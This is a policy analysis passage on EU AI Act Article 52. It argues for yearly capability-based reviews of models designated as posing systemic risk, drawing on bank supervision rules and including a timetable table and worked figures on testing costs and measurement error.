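If ease of replacement were a criterion for AI models, the assessment would depend partly on competitors. When a better model comes out, customers have an alternative to the old one, but those that have built products around the old model may still find it hard to replace. The Commission could use registers like those under DORA to see which businesses still depend on a designated model, without relying on the provider's figures.

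### A duty to review AI models

A yearly review would close the gap that Article 52 of the AI Act leaves for overtaken models by requiring the Commission to compare each model with the frontier, even if its provider never asked. Deadlines like the EBA's would also limit how long the Commission could take to decide on rebuttals and reassessments, for which Article 52 sets no time limit.

A fixed date would also help providers in court. In *Sweden v Commission*, the General Court ruled against the Commission for missing a deadline set by law. If the Commission missed a model's yearly review, the provider could make the same argument and would no longer have to prove first that the Commission had a duty to decide.

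The comparison would have to use capabilities, since a model's training compute never falls. The ECB's €30 billion asset threshold is fixed, like the AI Act's compute threshold, but the upper tier has not filled up with unimportant banks. The number of significant institutions fell from 129 at the end of 2015 to 112 ten years later, partly because of mergers. Banks also grow slowly. At 3% a year, a bank with €20 billion in assets would take almost 14 years to reach €30 billion. If the compute used in the largest training run triples every year, it grows by the same proportion in less than five months.

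### How long an AI model should wait

The three-year rule would be far too slow for AI. Suppose a model matches the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it launches on 1 October 2025, the record keeps rising by 14 points a year, and a model no longer qualifies once it is more than 10 points behind. This model would stop qualifying in mid-June 2026. The table shows how three timetables would apply to it. The token timetable is based on the Commission reviewing the model on the anniversary of its launch and using all the time it has.

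| Timetable | Dates that count | Extra duties end | Months after launch | Points behind by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review, as for tokens | 1 October 2026 | Late January 2027 | 16 | 18 |
| Bank timetable, with one year below | End of 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 27 | 32 |
| Bank timetable, with three years below | End of 2026, 2027 and 2028 | 1 January 2030 | 51 | 60 |

OpenAI kept GPT-4 in ChatGPT for 25 months. If this model stayed in use equally long, the three-year rule would end its systemic-risk status more than two years after its provider had retired it. The rule would affect only models that stay in use much longer, such as those with published weights, for which many of the extra duties have little practical effect.

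The reasons for a long wait are also weaker for AI. A bank's assets go up and down, whereas an overtaken model rarely catches up unless its provider improves it. Continuity matters less because the AI Office would still supervise the company after one of its models lost systemic-risk status.

Measurement error is a better reason to wait. Suppose a test wrongly places a leading model below the cut-off one time in five. If the errors are independent, the chance of n wrong results in a row is

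0.2^n,

which is 4% for two tests and 0.8% for three. Two tests six months apart would therefore prevent most mistaken exits, and would fit the half-yearly benchmark updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. Errors are not always independent, however. If a model keeps refusing certain questions or running into its output limit, it will score too low every time, and only a different test setup will reveal the mistake.

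Reviewing every model would take more work than reviewing every bank. The ECB can classify more than 2,000 institutions a year because banks report their assets anyway, and comparing a figure with €30 billion takes no time. The Commission would need up-to-date test results. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend six benchmarks and a limit of $1,000 for running each one. If that limit applies per model, a round of tests for the 77 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 would cost at most

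77 × 6 × $1,000 = $462,000.

The AI Office could probably cover this cost more easily than it could spare the staff time. It could avoid much of both by using published scores for models that are clearly far behind and running its own tests only on models near the cut-off.
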